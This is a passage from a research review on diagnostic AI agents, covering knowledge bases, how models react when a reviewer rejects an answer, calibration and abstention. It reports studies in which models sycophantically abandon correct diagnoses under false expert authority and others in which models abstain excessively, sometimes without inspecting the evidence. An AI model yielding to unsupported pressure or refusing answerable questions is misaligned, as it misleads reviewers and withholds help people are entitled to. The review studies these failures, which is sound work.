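Bayeshi, Kocaman and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent*, tested a small medical model on 915 difficult cases. The model diagnosed 24.0% correctly by itself and 60.1% as part of their system. They credit the whole gain to "workflow design alone", but the workflow searches more than 200 million scholarly records and supplies reusable diagnostic hints. Their own guidelines recommend switching off retrieval to measure its contribution. They work for John Snow Labs, which makes the product.

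*EviDx* (Zeng, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) turns written cases into patient records that an agent must query section by section. The agent can also consult medical literature, and a separate program, the observer, stops it from finishing too early. The ablation in the main results removes only the observer and leaves the literature in place. The comparison with a single agent changes the roles, tools and literature all at once.

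Their results depend heavily on the scoring method. On 100 cases from the medical journal JAMA, the full system raised the small model Qwen3-8B's score from 18% to 44% when it chose from a list of diagnoses. When the model had to name the diagnosis itself, its score rose from 8% to 10%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The system may have helped the model rule out options on the list, which a doctor would not have.

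To isolate the effect of clinical knowledge, an experiment would vary only the reference text. It would compare clinician-reviewed guidelines with unrelated medical text of the same length and with no text.

### How much each ingredient contributes

For computer failures, the best evidence is for access to live data, because Riddell and colleagues removed parts of it and measured the effect. Without alerts from performance measurements, most models got 7 to 15 points worse at locating the fault. Without alerts from logs, they got up to 13 points worse at identifying its type. But removing alerts about calls between programs, which were numerous and noisy, usually improved the diagnosis.

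Four of the six engineers who used ARGUS discussed its failures, and they similarly traced every one to something the agent couldn't access. A company whose agent keeps failing for this reason should consider giving it another data source before writing more entries.

Rigid procedures probably hurt the published agents, but nobody has measured how much. Bi and colleagues calculated the share of each agent's model calls that its software makes regardless of what the model decides, but this share doesn't predict which published agent does best. It is 51% for Flow-of-Action and 29% for RCA-Agent, yet Flow-of-Action has the higher average score. A better test, which Bi and colleagues suggest, would remove only the fixed steps from one of these agents.

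One direct comparison supports supplying agents with knowledge, although software wrote the knowledge. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) presents OpsHarness, which gives a general agent lessons drawn from past incidents on the same system. It got 59.0% of first answers right, compared with about 36% for the same kind of agent without the lessons, a figure implied by the reported relative gain of 63.4%. According to Bi and colleagues, OpsHarness learns from incidents whose causes are already labelled, so somebody had to supply the right answers.

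Some of those 23 points may come from a weakness in the tests. Bi and colleagues name RCAEval as one of the benchmarks in that study and note that its designers injected faults into only five programs per system. An agent that learned which five could guess correctly a fifth of the time without reading any data. OpsHarness has checks against overfitting, but this pattern would also hold for new incidents in the same benchmark, so a rule based on it might well pass those checks. Real systems also have components that fail often, and knowing which ones is useful, but it doesn't help when a different component fails.

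### How a past diagnosis can mislead

*Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) measures how reading about an earlier incident affects a model's diagnosis of a new one. The model was Qwen3-4B, which is very small, and the incidents came from a bank's computer system.

| Past incident in the context | First answer correct | Answer repeats the past cause |
|---|---|---|
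| Same cause as the new incident | 56% | 56% |
| Same cause, component names hidden | 21% | not given |
| Different cause | 9% | 44% |

An example with the same cause added 40 points to the starting score of 16%. With the component names hidden, such an example added only five. Most of the benefit therefore came from seeing the name of the faulty component rather than how somebody had diagnosed it. When the example had a different cause, the model still repeated that cause in 44% of its answers, and its accuracy fell below the starting score.

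This is a more serious problem for diagnosis than for looking up facts. The entry about MSEG is true whenever its conditions apply, but an accurate entry about a past incident can still point to the wrong cause today, and the closer the symptoms match, the more convincing it will be. The retail knowledge base in *Demand-Driven Context* includes such an entry, about the deployment script that ran in the wrong region. If orders went to "backordered" for some other reason, the agent would still find an explanation that fits the symptom.

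A larger model would probably copy less, but the tendency isn't limited to copying. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), on software faults in self-driving heavy vehicles, warns that agents tend to stop at the first explanation that fits. In the runs that Riddell and colleagues examined, models that fixed on one hypothesis early were at least 45% less likely to be right than models that didn't. Hard cases could cause both early fixation and wrong answers, so this doesn't prove that fixating early leads to errors.

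The vehicle project has several agents analyse each failure separately, using different methods, and counts their agreement as support for a cause. That is reasonable if the agents work from the evidence alone. If they all read the same past diagnosis first, they could agree because they share its mistake.

Senja and colleagues took precautions against this in ARGUS. Kubernetes alerts use similar words for unrelated problems, so the researchers set a minimum similarity for retrieving a past incident. Their software also rejects a final report unless the agent has collected certain kinds of live evidence, such as the state of the failing program and its logs. They didn't test either precaution separately. An expert who writes up an incident could add a third precaution by recording the observation that ruled out the other likely causes, so that the next agent could check for it before accepting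 the same explanation.

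## Experiments on how models respond when an answer is rejected

An engineer who thinks an agent has blamed the wrong program will usually say so and ask for another diagnosis. In the online shop example, the cart failed because a configuration fault had cut off the inventory program. If the agent blames the cart, the engineer can just say that this is wrong, point to the refused connections in the cart's log, or name inventory as the cause. The engineer may speak as the person who built the system or pass on a colleague's guess. The engineer may also wrongly reject a diagnosis that correctly blames inventory.

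Researchers have varied all of these, but mostly on quiz questions and written medical cases, where the model answers without tools. An agent that can search logs could collect more evidence when told only that its answer is wrong, so it might do better than the models in these experiments.

### Repaired and abandoned answers

The repair rate is the share of wrong answers that a model corrects after a rejection, and the abandonment rate is the share of right answers that it gives up. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls these changes progressive and regressive sycophancy, and notes that the progressive kind isn't clearly an error. A single figure for how often answers change doesn't separate the two. According to *PARROT* (2025), the SycEval benchmark found sycophancy in about 58% of cases, but most of the changes it counted were from wrong to right.

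Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a user challenges every one. If the model has a repair rate of 60% and an abandonment rate of 15%, it fixes 12 of the wrong answers and abandons 12 of the right ones. Its accuracy stays at 80%, even though it fixed most of its mistakes.

According to *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026), challenging every answer changes accuracy by (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*, where *a* is the starting accuracy, *c* the repair rate and *k* the abandonment rate. A more accurate model has more right answers to abandon, so challenging every answer helps only when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), which in this example is 0.60/0.75, or 80%.

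An expert reviewer challenges answers selectively. If the reviewer rejects 18 of the 20 wrong answers and only 4 of the 80 right ones, the same two rates give about 11 repairs and less than one loss, and accuracy rises to about 90%. The model is no better at using criticism than before, but the reviewer has supplied the knowledge of which answers to reject. A gain after expert review therefore can't be credited to the model alone.

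### Challenges that add no information

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) recounts a 2023 study in which Jie Huang and colleagues found that models asked to review their own reasoning without outside information often failed to improve and sometimes did worse. In the FlipFlop experiment, also from 2023, a simulated user asked models "Are you sure?" The models reversed about 46% of their answers and lost 17% of their accuracy on average, according to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026).

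Later results are more mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports gains from self-correction both with and without outside sources, though the gains were steadier with them. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that larger models and models trained to reason gave in less than others of the same family. But in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), weaker models fixed their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, perhaps because the stronger model had already avoided the easy mistakes.

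Lee's experiment suggests that some of the older pessimism arose because models had too few tokens for their replies. Small open models answered four-option questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The user then wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", whether or not the answer was right. Lee limited the reply to 96 tokens in some runs and 1,024 in others before recording the final answer.

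| Model and test | Reply limit (tokens) | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers abandoned | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 12.3% | 8.4% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 43.2% | 13.6% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 21.8% | 13.0% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 43.1% | 12.6% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 21.3% | 3.6% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 49.6% | 3.6% | +3.9 |
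| OLMo-2-7B, ARC | 1,024 | 36.8% | 12.8% | −1.2 |

With more room, the Qwen models repaired far more wrong answers and abandoned only a few more right ones. A model that switched to another option at random would be right a third of the time, so repair rates of 43% to 50% can't come from ruling out the rejected answer alone. The OLMo loss is small enough to be chance, but it is consistent with the break-even rule. At OLMo's rates of repair and abandonment, a challenge raises accuracy only when starting accuracy is below 74.2%, and OLMo started at 76.6%.

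High confidence only partly prevented Qwen3-4B from abandoning right answers. Even with full replies, it abandoned 11.3% of those to which it had assigned a probability of at least 90%. Telling a model to stand firm has had mixed results. In Lee's short-reply runs, an instruction not to change an answer without a reason made no measurable difference to Qwen3-4B. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), an instruction against deferring raised a Qwen model's share of right answers by up to 7.2 percentage points.

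The larger commercial models differ in how they respond to a challenge. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven of them, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on short moral stories and arithmetic. They compared each challenge with an otherwise identical conversation without it, to separate the challenge's effect from the model's ordinary variation. On the moral stories, a user who stated the opposite opinion moved GPT-5-mini's verdict 38 points more often than no challenge did, while a mild dispute with no stated opinion added only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opinion added 13 points and the dispute 22. Neither challenge moved Claude Opus 5's verdicts. Across models, how often a model yielded to an opinion was almost unrelated to how often it yielded to a dispute.

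The moral stories have no agreed answers, so those changes can't be counted as corrections or mistakes. On the arithmetic, Huang and Zhang found that one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without writing out any work. A company can't assume that a model chosen for resisting one kind of challenge will resist another.

Alnasser and colleagues challenged 14 models on facts, explanations and advice, and used another model to classify 32,340 replies. The models kept the original claim in 65.0% of replies, softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1% and substituted a different claim in 1.5%. About 96% of the original answers to the factual questions were right, so keeping the claim was usually correct on those. The share of dropped claims ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for an older DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters.

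What the user challenged also mattered. Models kept their advice 9.4 points more often than their average for advice when the user questioned the evidence for it, but 6.7 points less often than that average when the user questioned their right to give it ("You're not qualified to advise on this"), although that remark has no bearing on whether the advice is good.

### Telling the model what is right

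Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the verdict "you are wrong" from the suggested answer that often comes with it. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, about 119 of them correctly, and Tran then tried different replies to those same first answers.

| User's message | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Right answers abandoned (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer again, changing only if sure | 0 | 5 |
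| "I think that's wrong", no alternative | 12 | 71 |
| The right answer, stated plainly | 57 | 10 |
| "Wrong", plus the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| A wrong answer, stated plainly | 1 | 77 |
| "Wrong", plus a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

(The losses in the two rows where the user gave the right answer come mostly from Tran's scoring software, which didn't always recognise another wording of the same answer.)

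Challenging an answer without supplying another did much more harm than good here. The model abandoned 60% of its correct answers and repaired 15% of its errors. Supplying the right answer repaired 70% to 80% of the errors, and also telling the model it was "wrong" made little difference. The model readily accepted false answers too. In a larger test, for most combinations of model and question set, supplying the right answer repaired at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing with the model.

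Tran's bare challenge worked much worse than Lee's. Tran asked for brief answers to open questions, most of which depended on recalling a name, and a model that doesn't know a name can't produce it by reasoning longer. Lee's models chose from four options and had room to reason about each. For a private company fact, Tran's set-up is probably the better guide, because the agent has nothing to reason from until somebody supplies the fact.

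A correction can supply supporting evidence instead of stating the answer. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, gave four small open models a reference note after a wrong answer. The models then corrected 54% to 64% of their errors on average. When the user presented the same text as a personal opinion ("I think..."), they corrected 40% to 56%. The notes worked best on maths problems, where they contained a worked solution and the models corrected 67% to 90% of errors. On common misconceptions, where the notes were drawn from Wikipedia pages, the models corrected only 7% to 17%.

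Ma and colleagues also measured how often models yield without evidence. When a user merely suggested a wrong answer, the models abandoned between 17% and 74% of their right ones. Training a model to resist such suggestions made it less likely to accept valid corrections on some tasks. On a set of fact-checking questions, training Llama 3.1 this way lowered the share of right answers it abandoned by 33 percentage points, but also lowered the share of errors it corrected when given reference notes by 54 points. On another question set, the same kind of training improved both rates. Anyone choosing a model for its resistance to wrong suggestions should also check that it accepts valid corrections.

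False corrections do more damage when they come with reasoning. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), two simpler kinds of wrong suggestion reduced performance by 11% and 7%, while a wrong solution written by one of the tested models reduced it by 34%. A reviewer who argues carefully for a mistaken diagnosis may therefore do more harm than one who rejects the answer without explanation.

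### Failing to use correct feedback

A reviewer can explain where a mistake lies, which gives the model more than "wrong" but less than the full answer. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of feedback under very favourable conditions. When a model got a problem wrong, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and sometimes a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The first model could retry up to ten times, with every earlier attempt and comment in its context.

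Explanations raised scores substantially. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% with explanations and about 47% when told only that each answer was wrong. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 96.5% with explanations and 86% without them. Most of the improvement came within the first two to four retries. Scores then levelled off below what the models would have achieved by using all the feedback.

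The researchers classified the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet hadn't solved after ten retries. In 63% to 100% of them, depending on the task and whether the model used extended reasoning, the model had failed to use clear, correct feedback. Poor feedback accounted for most of the rest. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out, although trying each of the four options once would have produced the right answer by the fourth attempt.

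Forcing the model to avoid its earlier answers improved the scores but didn't close the gap. Neither confidence in the first answer nor familiarity with the subject explained which errors persisted. Different models got stuck on different questions, so passing a persistent error to another model may help. The models tested are well behind today's, so the failure rates are probably out of date. Jiang and colleagues never rejected a right answer, so the experiment also can't measure how often models abandon right answers.

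### ROUNDS and the reviewer's stated authority

In a correction loop, the agent has reason to trust the reviewer, who is usually an expert. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models trust the expert when the expert is wrong. Seven models read 1,035 written medical cases one piece of evidence at a time, then gave a diagnosis in their own words. The researchers replied with somebody else's opinion, which always named a wrong disease and contained no new findings, and asked the model to reconsider.

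The opinion came from "several experienced clinicians who independently reviewed this case" in one version and from several neighbours with no medical training in the other. The wrong disease was the same in both, and the model could decline to give a diagnosis before or after the advice.

The paper reports losses as a share of all cases. Dividing them by each model's accuracy without advice gives the approximate abandonment rates below, which include cases where the model ended up declining to answer. The last column covers only correct diagnoses that became wrong.

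| Model | Right diagnoses abandoned after clinicians' advice | Right diagnoses abandoned after neighbours' advice | Wrong replacements that match the clinicians' suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 21% | 3% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11% | 4% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13% | 4% | 73% |
| MedGemma-27B | 62% | 3% | 97% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 54% | 13% | 91% |
| Med42-70B | 67% | 4% | 96% |
| Med42-8B | 87% | 13% | 96% |

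The clinicians' advice cut MedGemma-27B's accuracy from 61% to 25%, while the neighbours' advice left it almost unchanged. The four medical models abandoned far more correct diagnoses than the three general ones. Medical training may not be the cause, because Fang and colleagues didn't test the same model before and after it.

After the clinicians' advice, all seven models withdrew some correct diagnoses without offering another, but more often replaced them with wrong ones. GPT-5-mini, for example, replaced 116 and withdrew 43. The instructions not to decline a case merely because it was difficult may have discouraged withdrawals, but they also applied before the advice.

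The message from clinicians also sounded more certain than the one from neighbours and mentioned independent reviews, so Fang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini again with only the source changed. It scored 64.9% after clinicians' advice and 71.8% after neighbours' advice. That gap of about 7 points is half the 14-point gap in the main experiment, so both the stated source and the wording around it affected the score.

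If several experienced doctors really had reviewed a case independently and agreed, a model that is 61% accurate might be right to prefer their diagnosis. In the experiment the doctors were always wrong, but the model couldn't know that. ROUNDS shows that when the doctors are wrong, most of these models readily give up a correct diagnosis, and some almost always do. It doesn't estimate how often this would happen in a real clinic, which also depends on how often the doctors there are wrong.

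In another test, the models read that five clinicians disagreed, with one to four of them supporting the right disease. Each added supporter raised accuracy in all seven models, even when the majority still favored the same disease. As a separate control, Fang and colleagues named both diseases without giving vote counts. GPT-5-mini scored 59.4% when the advice named only the wrong disease, 82.9% when it named both, 62.4% when one clinician in five supported the right disease and 90.0% when four did. Med42-8B scored 9.8%, 66.1%, 20.1% and 91.6% in the same four conditions.

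Naming both diseases raised GPT-5-mini's score above its unaided level of about 73%. Recognising a diagnosis is easier than producing one. Across the seven models, accuracy averaged 76.9% with a list of options and 57.0% without. A reviewer who suspects a cause but isn't sure would do better to offer the agent two candidates than to insist on one, provided one of the two is correct.

How the votes were presented also affected Qwen3.8-27B, which the researchers tested on 200 cases. When one clinician in five supported the right disease, the model scored 46.0% if a single sentence summarised the votes and 63.8% if each clinician spoke separately. GPT-5-mini scored about the same either way.

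The accuracy figures are probably too high. GPT-5-mini graded most of the diagnoses, and two resident physicians confirmed only 46 of the 67 ratings in which it had accepted a match. But when Fang and colleagues scored by fixed rules instead, the clinicians' advice still did more harm than the neighbours' in every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model they tried, fell from 84% to 68% after the clinicians' advice. They tested it on only 50 cases, so this is a net loss of eight correct diagnoses.

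### Confidence under criticism

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured how much criticism lowers a model's confidence. Their main test had Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city. The model then received a fictional adviser's answer and stated accuracy, and chose again. The researchers calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options.

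Bayes' rule determines how much an ideal reasoner should change its confidence. If a model is 80% sure and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to about 63%, and it should keep its answer. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice changed its confidence, on average, about 2.6 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule. In the example above, a drop that large would take the model from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch answers. Advice that agreed with Gemma changed its confidence by close to the right amount.

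Showing the model its own earlier answer had the opposite effect. After opposing advice, the model switched answers in 85% of cases when the researchers hid its earlier answer, but in only 39% when they showed it. Showing the answer made the model overconfident even without any advice. An agent may therefore defend a rejected diagnosis more when it is still in the conversation than it would in a fresh session.

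A fresh session helps only if it includes the correction. In Tran's experiment, restarting the conversation fixed none of the 81 trivia errors, while supplying the right answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing. Hiding the rejected answer would also make the agent more open to false corrections, as well as true ones.

The confidence that a model states in words can follow yet another pattern. In Tran's test, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the user said its answer was wrong and gave the right one, even though its accuracy rose from about 60% to 85%. Phi-4's stated confidence rose after the same message. In the sixth incident of *Demand-Driven Context*, the agent's score didn't change after the expert's first rejection.

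### Five ways a second attempt can go

These experiments and that incident show five behaviours after a rejection. The ROUNDS figures in the table describe outcomes after clinicians' advice, as approximate shares of all the diagnoses a model initially got right.

| Behaviour | Example from the online shop | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | The agent drops the cart and names inventory | 3% to 50% of wrong answers after a bare challenge, in the tests by Lee and Tran (lowest for a very small model limited to short replies) |
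| Repetition | The agent blames the cart again | 67 of Tran's 81 errors came back word for word after a request to answer again |
| Switch to another unsupported cause | The agent drops the cart and blames the payment program | 1% to 5% in ROUNDS became a wrong disease that nobody had suggested |
| Surrender | The agent had named inventory, the engineer insists on the cart, and the agent agrees | 5% to 78% in ROUNDS became the suggested disease |
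| Invention | The agent blames a message queue that the shop doesn't have | No measured rate |

Researchers know much less about switching, where a model replaces one wrong answer with another, than about repair or surrender. Most of these studies count both switching and repetition as unrepaired. An engineer can easily spot repetition, but a new wrong cause takes time to investigate and can look like progress. Multiple-choice tests also understate the problem, because they offer only three alternatives, while a computer failure may have hundreds of possible causes.

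The only example of invention is the imaginary data pipeline in the sixth incident. A multiple-choice test can't detect this behaviour, since the model can't make up an option. A program could check each component that a second attempt mentions against a list of the company's systems, though a wrong explanation built from real components would pass.

### Wording the correction and reading the retry

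To get a right answer immediately, the correction should contain the missing fact and preferably its source. In another of Tran's tests, four models that had kept a wrong answer received one sentence retrieved from a relevant document. Sentences containing the answer repaired 67% to 76% of the errors, while those without it repaired only 2% to 12% and made the models lose between 22% and 70% of answers that had been right. A long entry about a system could do similar damage if it omits the fact in question.

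As in the sixth incident, the retry then shows little about the agent's ability. A reviewer who wants to know more can give the correction in stages: first that the answer is wrong, then where to look, and only then the cause. If the agent succeeds after the first message, it could already reach the answer with what it had. If it succeeds after the second, it probably needed a better search procedure. If it needs the third, the store lacked a fact or the agent couldn't use the one it had. During an outage, the engineer should give the cause immediately.

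A reviewer who doesn't know the right answer can learn a little by asking "Are you sure?". Lee's figures for Qwen3-4B on MMLU, with full replies, imply that answers the model kept were right at least 75% of the time and its new answers at most 62% of the time, compared with 66% for all answers before the challenge. The reviewer can therefore trust an unchanged answer somewhat more, but still needs to check a new one.

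An apology doesn't reliably show that a model has changed its answer. Alnasser and colleagues found that models kept their original claim in 58.7% of the replies that contained an apology and 68.1% of those that didn't. A reviewer could take "I apologise, you're right" for a correction and miss that the diagnosis hasn't changed. Asking the agent why it made the mistake may not help either, because *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own error can be inconsistent with its accuracy and confidence in other sessions.

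Two easy controls would make a retry more informative. The reviewer can rerun the original task without the rejection, as Huang and Zhang did, to see whether the answer would have changed anyway. The reviewer can also reject an answer known to be right, in the same wording. If the agent abandons that answer too, its agreement with the reviewer in the first case is weak evidence that it understood the correction.

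## Whether confidence matches accuracy once context is supplied

Reviewers rarely have time to check every answer an agent gives. If the agent states its confidence in each answer, they can check the low-confidence answers and accept the rest, but only if those confidence levels are reliable. A well-calibrated agent is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. Adding a knowledge base changes both the agent's accuracy and its confidence, so the two can stop matching.

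### Two measures, worked on ten answers

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. For *N* answers, with *p* for the confidence in each answer (from 0 to 1) and *y* for its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), the formula is:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *y*)²

A perfect score is 0, and an agent that always says 50% scores 0.25.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width. It takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

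ECE = Σ (answers in bin / *N*) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose an agent answers ten questions about a company's systems, first without the knowledge base and then with it.

| Question | Confidence without | Right? | Squared error | Confidence with | Right? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | yes | 0.16 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.6 | yes | 0.16 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
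| 3 | 0.6 | yes | 0.16 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.6 | no | 0.36 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.6 | no | 0.36 | 0.9 | no | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.2 | yes | 0.64 | 0.8 | yes | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.2 | no | 0.04 | 0.8 | yes | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.2 | no | 0.04 | 0.8 | no | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.2 | no | 0.04 | 0.8 | no | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.2 | no | 0.04 | 0.8 | no | 0.64 |

Without the knowledge base, three of the five answers given with 60% confidence are right, as is one of the five given with 20% confidence. Confidence equals accuracy in both bins, so the ECE is 0. The squared errors for the ten answers add up to 2.00, so the Brier score is 0.20.

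With the knowledge base, the squared errors add up to 2.85, for a Brier score of 0.285. Four of the five answers given at 90% confidence are right, a gap of 0.1 between confidence and accuracy. Two of the five given at 80% are right, a gap of 0.4. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25. Both measures are worse than before, even though accuracy has risen from 40% to 60%. An engineer who acts on any answer above 75% confidence would have acted on none of the first ten answers but all of the second ten, four of which are wrong.

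The confidence still ranks the answers as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.71 in both runs. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Someone who had graded enough answers could therefore correct the scale by reading 90% as 80% and 80% as 40%.

A low ECE can also be uninformative. If the agent had said 60% for every answer in the second run, its ECE would be 0 and its Brier score 0.24, both better than before, but a reviewer could not tell which answers to check. *Knowing the Store* (2026) reports a real case in which only 5.95% of outcomes were positive. Guessing that rate every time gives an ECE of 0.0000 and a Brier score of 0.0560, and a model's rescaled scores improved the Brier score only to 0.0519.

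Ten answers are far too few to test whether confidence matches accuracy. Even a perfectly calibrated agent that gives five answers at 60% confidence gets exactly three right only about 35% of the time.

### Why rising confidence proves little

In the first incident of *Demand-Driven Context*, the agent's self-rated confidence rose from 1 to 4 out of 5 after it received the expert's facts. Some rise is appropriate when an agent learns something useful, but we need graded answers to tell whether the rise matches the improvement in accuracy. In the worked example, average confidence rose by 45 points and accuracy by 20.

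Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, measured the confidence and accuracy of a very small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on general-knowledge questions. It got 15.5% right from memory, 34.3% with a search tool and 43.1% after training to use the tool. On questions it got wrong in all three conditions, its average confidence rose from 0.879 to 0.901 and then 0.948.

The paper concludes that search makes calibration worse, but its measure excludes correct answers. Without search, the agent was about 88% sure and 15.5% accurate, so it was overconfident by about 72 points. With search, its accuracy was 43.1%, so even complete certainty would have made it overconfident by only 57 points. Its overall overconfidence therefore probably fell, although its wrong answers became harder to spot.

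Tools that run code instead lowered confidence in wrong answers. On a set of maths problems, training the model to use a code interpreter reduced that confidence from 0.971 to 0.890 and raised accuracy from 63.4% to 77.0%. Xuan and colleagues suggest that a program's output can contradict a wrong answer, which search results seldom do.

### Incomplete context and the loss of "I don't know"

An agent that lacks a fact can abstain, or decline to answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, studied how retrieved text affects this choice. They call a context sufficient if it supports a definite and plausible answer, whether or not that answer is true. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question about which laboratory's Room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that names CERN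 is sufficient, but one that only explains what the error means is insufficient, even though it is on topic.

Retrieval made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from abstaining on 84.1% of questions to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. Accuracy also rose, and the models correctly answered some questions they had abstained on before, so the drop isn't bad in itself. But the small model Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% when the context was insufficient. Questions for which retrieval fails are probably harder than average, which may explain some of that rise.

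Blocking every answer when the context is insufficient would also block correct ones. The larger models still got 35% to 62% of such questions right, by guessing between two options or filling the gap from memory. Joren and colleagues got better results by having a separate model label each context as sufficient or not, then using both the label and the answering model's confidence to decide when to abstain. Among the questions answered, the share answered correctly rose by 2% to 10%. This indirectly supports marking missing facts in a knowledge base, where a curator could write "nobody has recorded why" instead of leaving a gap. The labels in the study came from software, so it did not test whether a curator's note would help.

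### Permission to abstain, and its price

Models newer than the now-obsolete ones in *Sufficient Context* also fill gaps when they aren't told not to. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) asked three-part questions, such as whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the applicant needs and whether an average of 70% is enough. The reference material often covered only one or two parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for about 90%.

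Mohammadi then added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover a part. The rates fell to 0% and 6%, but Llama also began to withhold 7% of the answers that the material covered. The test has only 30 cases, all written by one author, but an instruction this short is worth trying on any knowledge base.

Stronger models can abstain too readily. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests agents on questions about satellite images and accepts "insufficient evidence" as an answer. On the 12 questions where this was the correct answer, ten models each chose it in at least 30 of 36 runs, while Gemini 3 Flash chose it in 5. The table covers 41 other questions, which needed a map and had answers. Its last column is calculated from the other two.

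| Model | Abstained | Right when it answered | Right in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 8.1% | 77.9% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8.9% | 75.9% | 69% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.3% | 92.4% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.5% | 98.0% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 66.7% | 85.4% | 28% |

GPT-6 Astra was almost always right when it answered, but it gave far fewer right answers than GPT-6 Sol. On the wider set of image-recognition questions, the three cautious models usually abstained after two or three tool calls, mostly without looking at an image. An agent with a knowledge base could similarly report that a fact is missing without having opened the entry, so a reviewer should check the log before writing a new one.

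A model's accuracy is a poor predictor of whether it will abstain. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), two Gemini models differed by 0.003 in accuracy and by 0.42 in how often they answered questions whose right answer the researchers had removed. Offering "none" as an option reduced such answers for every model but made ten of the eleven abstain more often when they shouldn't. But in *When Confidence Fails* (2026), which removed the right answer from clinical questions, even the better models chose the option "insufficient information" less than 40% of the time.

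### When the entry itself is wrong

Instructing a model to abstain protects against a missing entry but does much less against a false one. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) instructed three small models to abstain if the context wasn't enough, and gave them passages that either lacked the answer or had somebody else's name in place of the right one. The models answered at most 3% of the questions when the answer was missing, but 41.6% when a passage contained the false name, and 63% of those answers repeated that name. The models were following the instruction, since the false passage did contain an answer.

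A model's confidence is a poor signal of errors caused by contradictory context. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave small models a correct passage along with two that contradicted it. Average confidence stayed about the same as with the correct passage alone, but expected calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, rose by 31.6% for one model and 35.1% for another. Adding irrelevant passages instead made the models more confident.

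Including the date an entry was last checked could help with facts that have since changed, because an outdated entry otherwise reads just like a current one. The evidence is mostly Navakoti's count of failures in which the agent trusted an outdated description, not a comparison of agents with and without dates. A date also doesn't help with entries that were already wrong when the expert approved them.

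### What a checker's rejection is worth

A second model call can check an answer before a person sees it. Chen (2026) tested this on rare diseases in *CausalOdyssey*. One call to the model Gemma 4 26B ranks the possible diagnoses. Ordinary software then gathers evidence about the top diagnosis, such as typical symptoms missing from the patient's record. A separate call to the same model uses this evidence to confirm, flag or refute the diagnosis.

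| Verdict | Share of patients | Top diagnosis right |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | 57.6% | 51.4% |
| Flag | 29.8% | 15.5% |
| Refute | 12.6% | 12.1% |
| All patients | | 35.3% |

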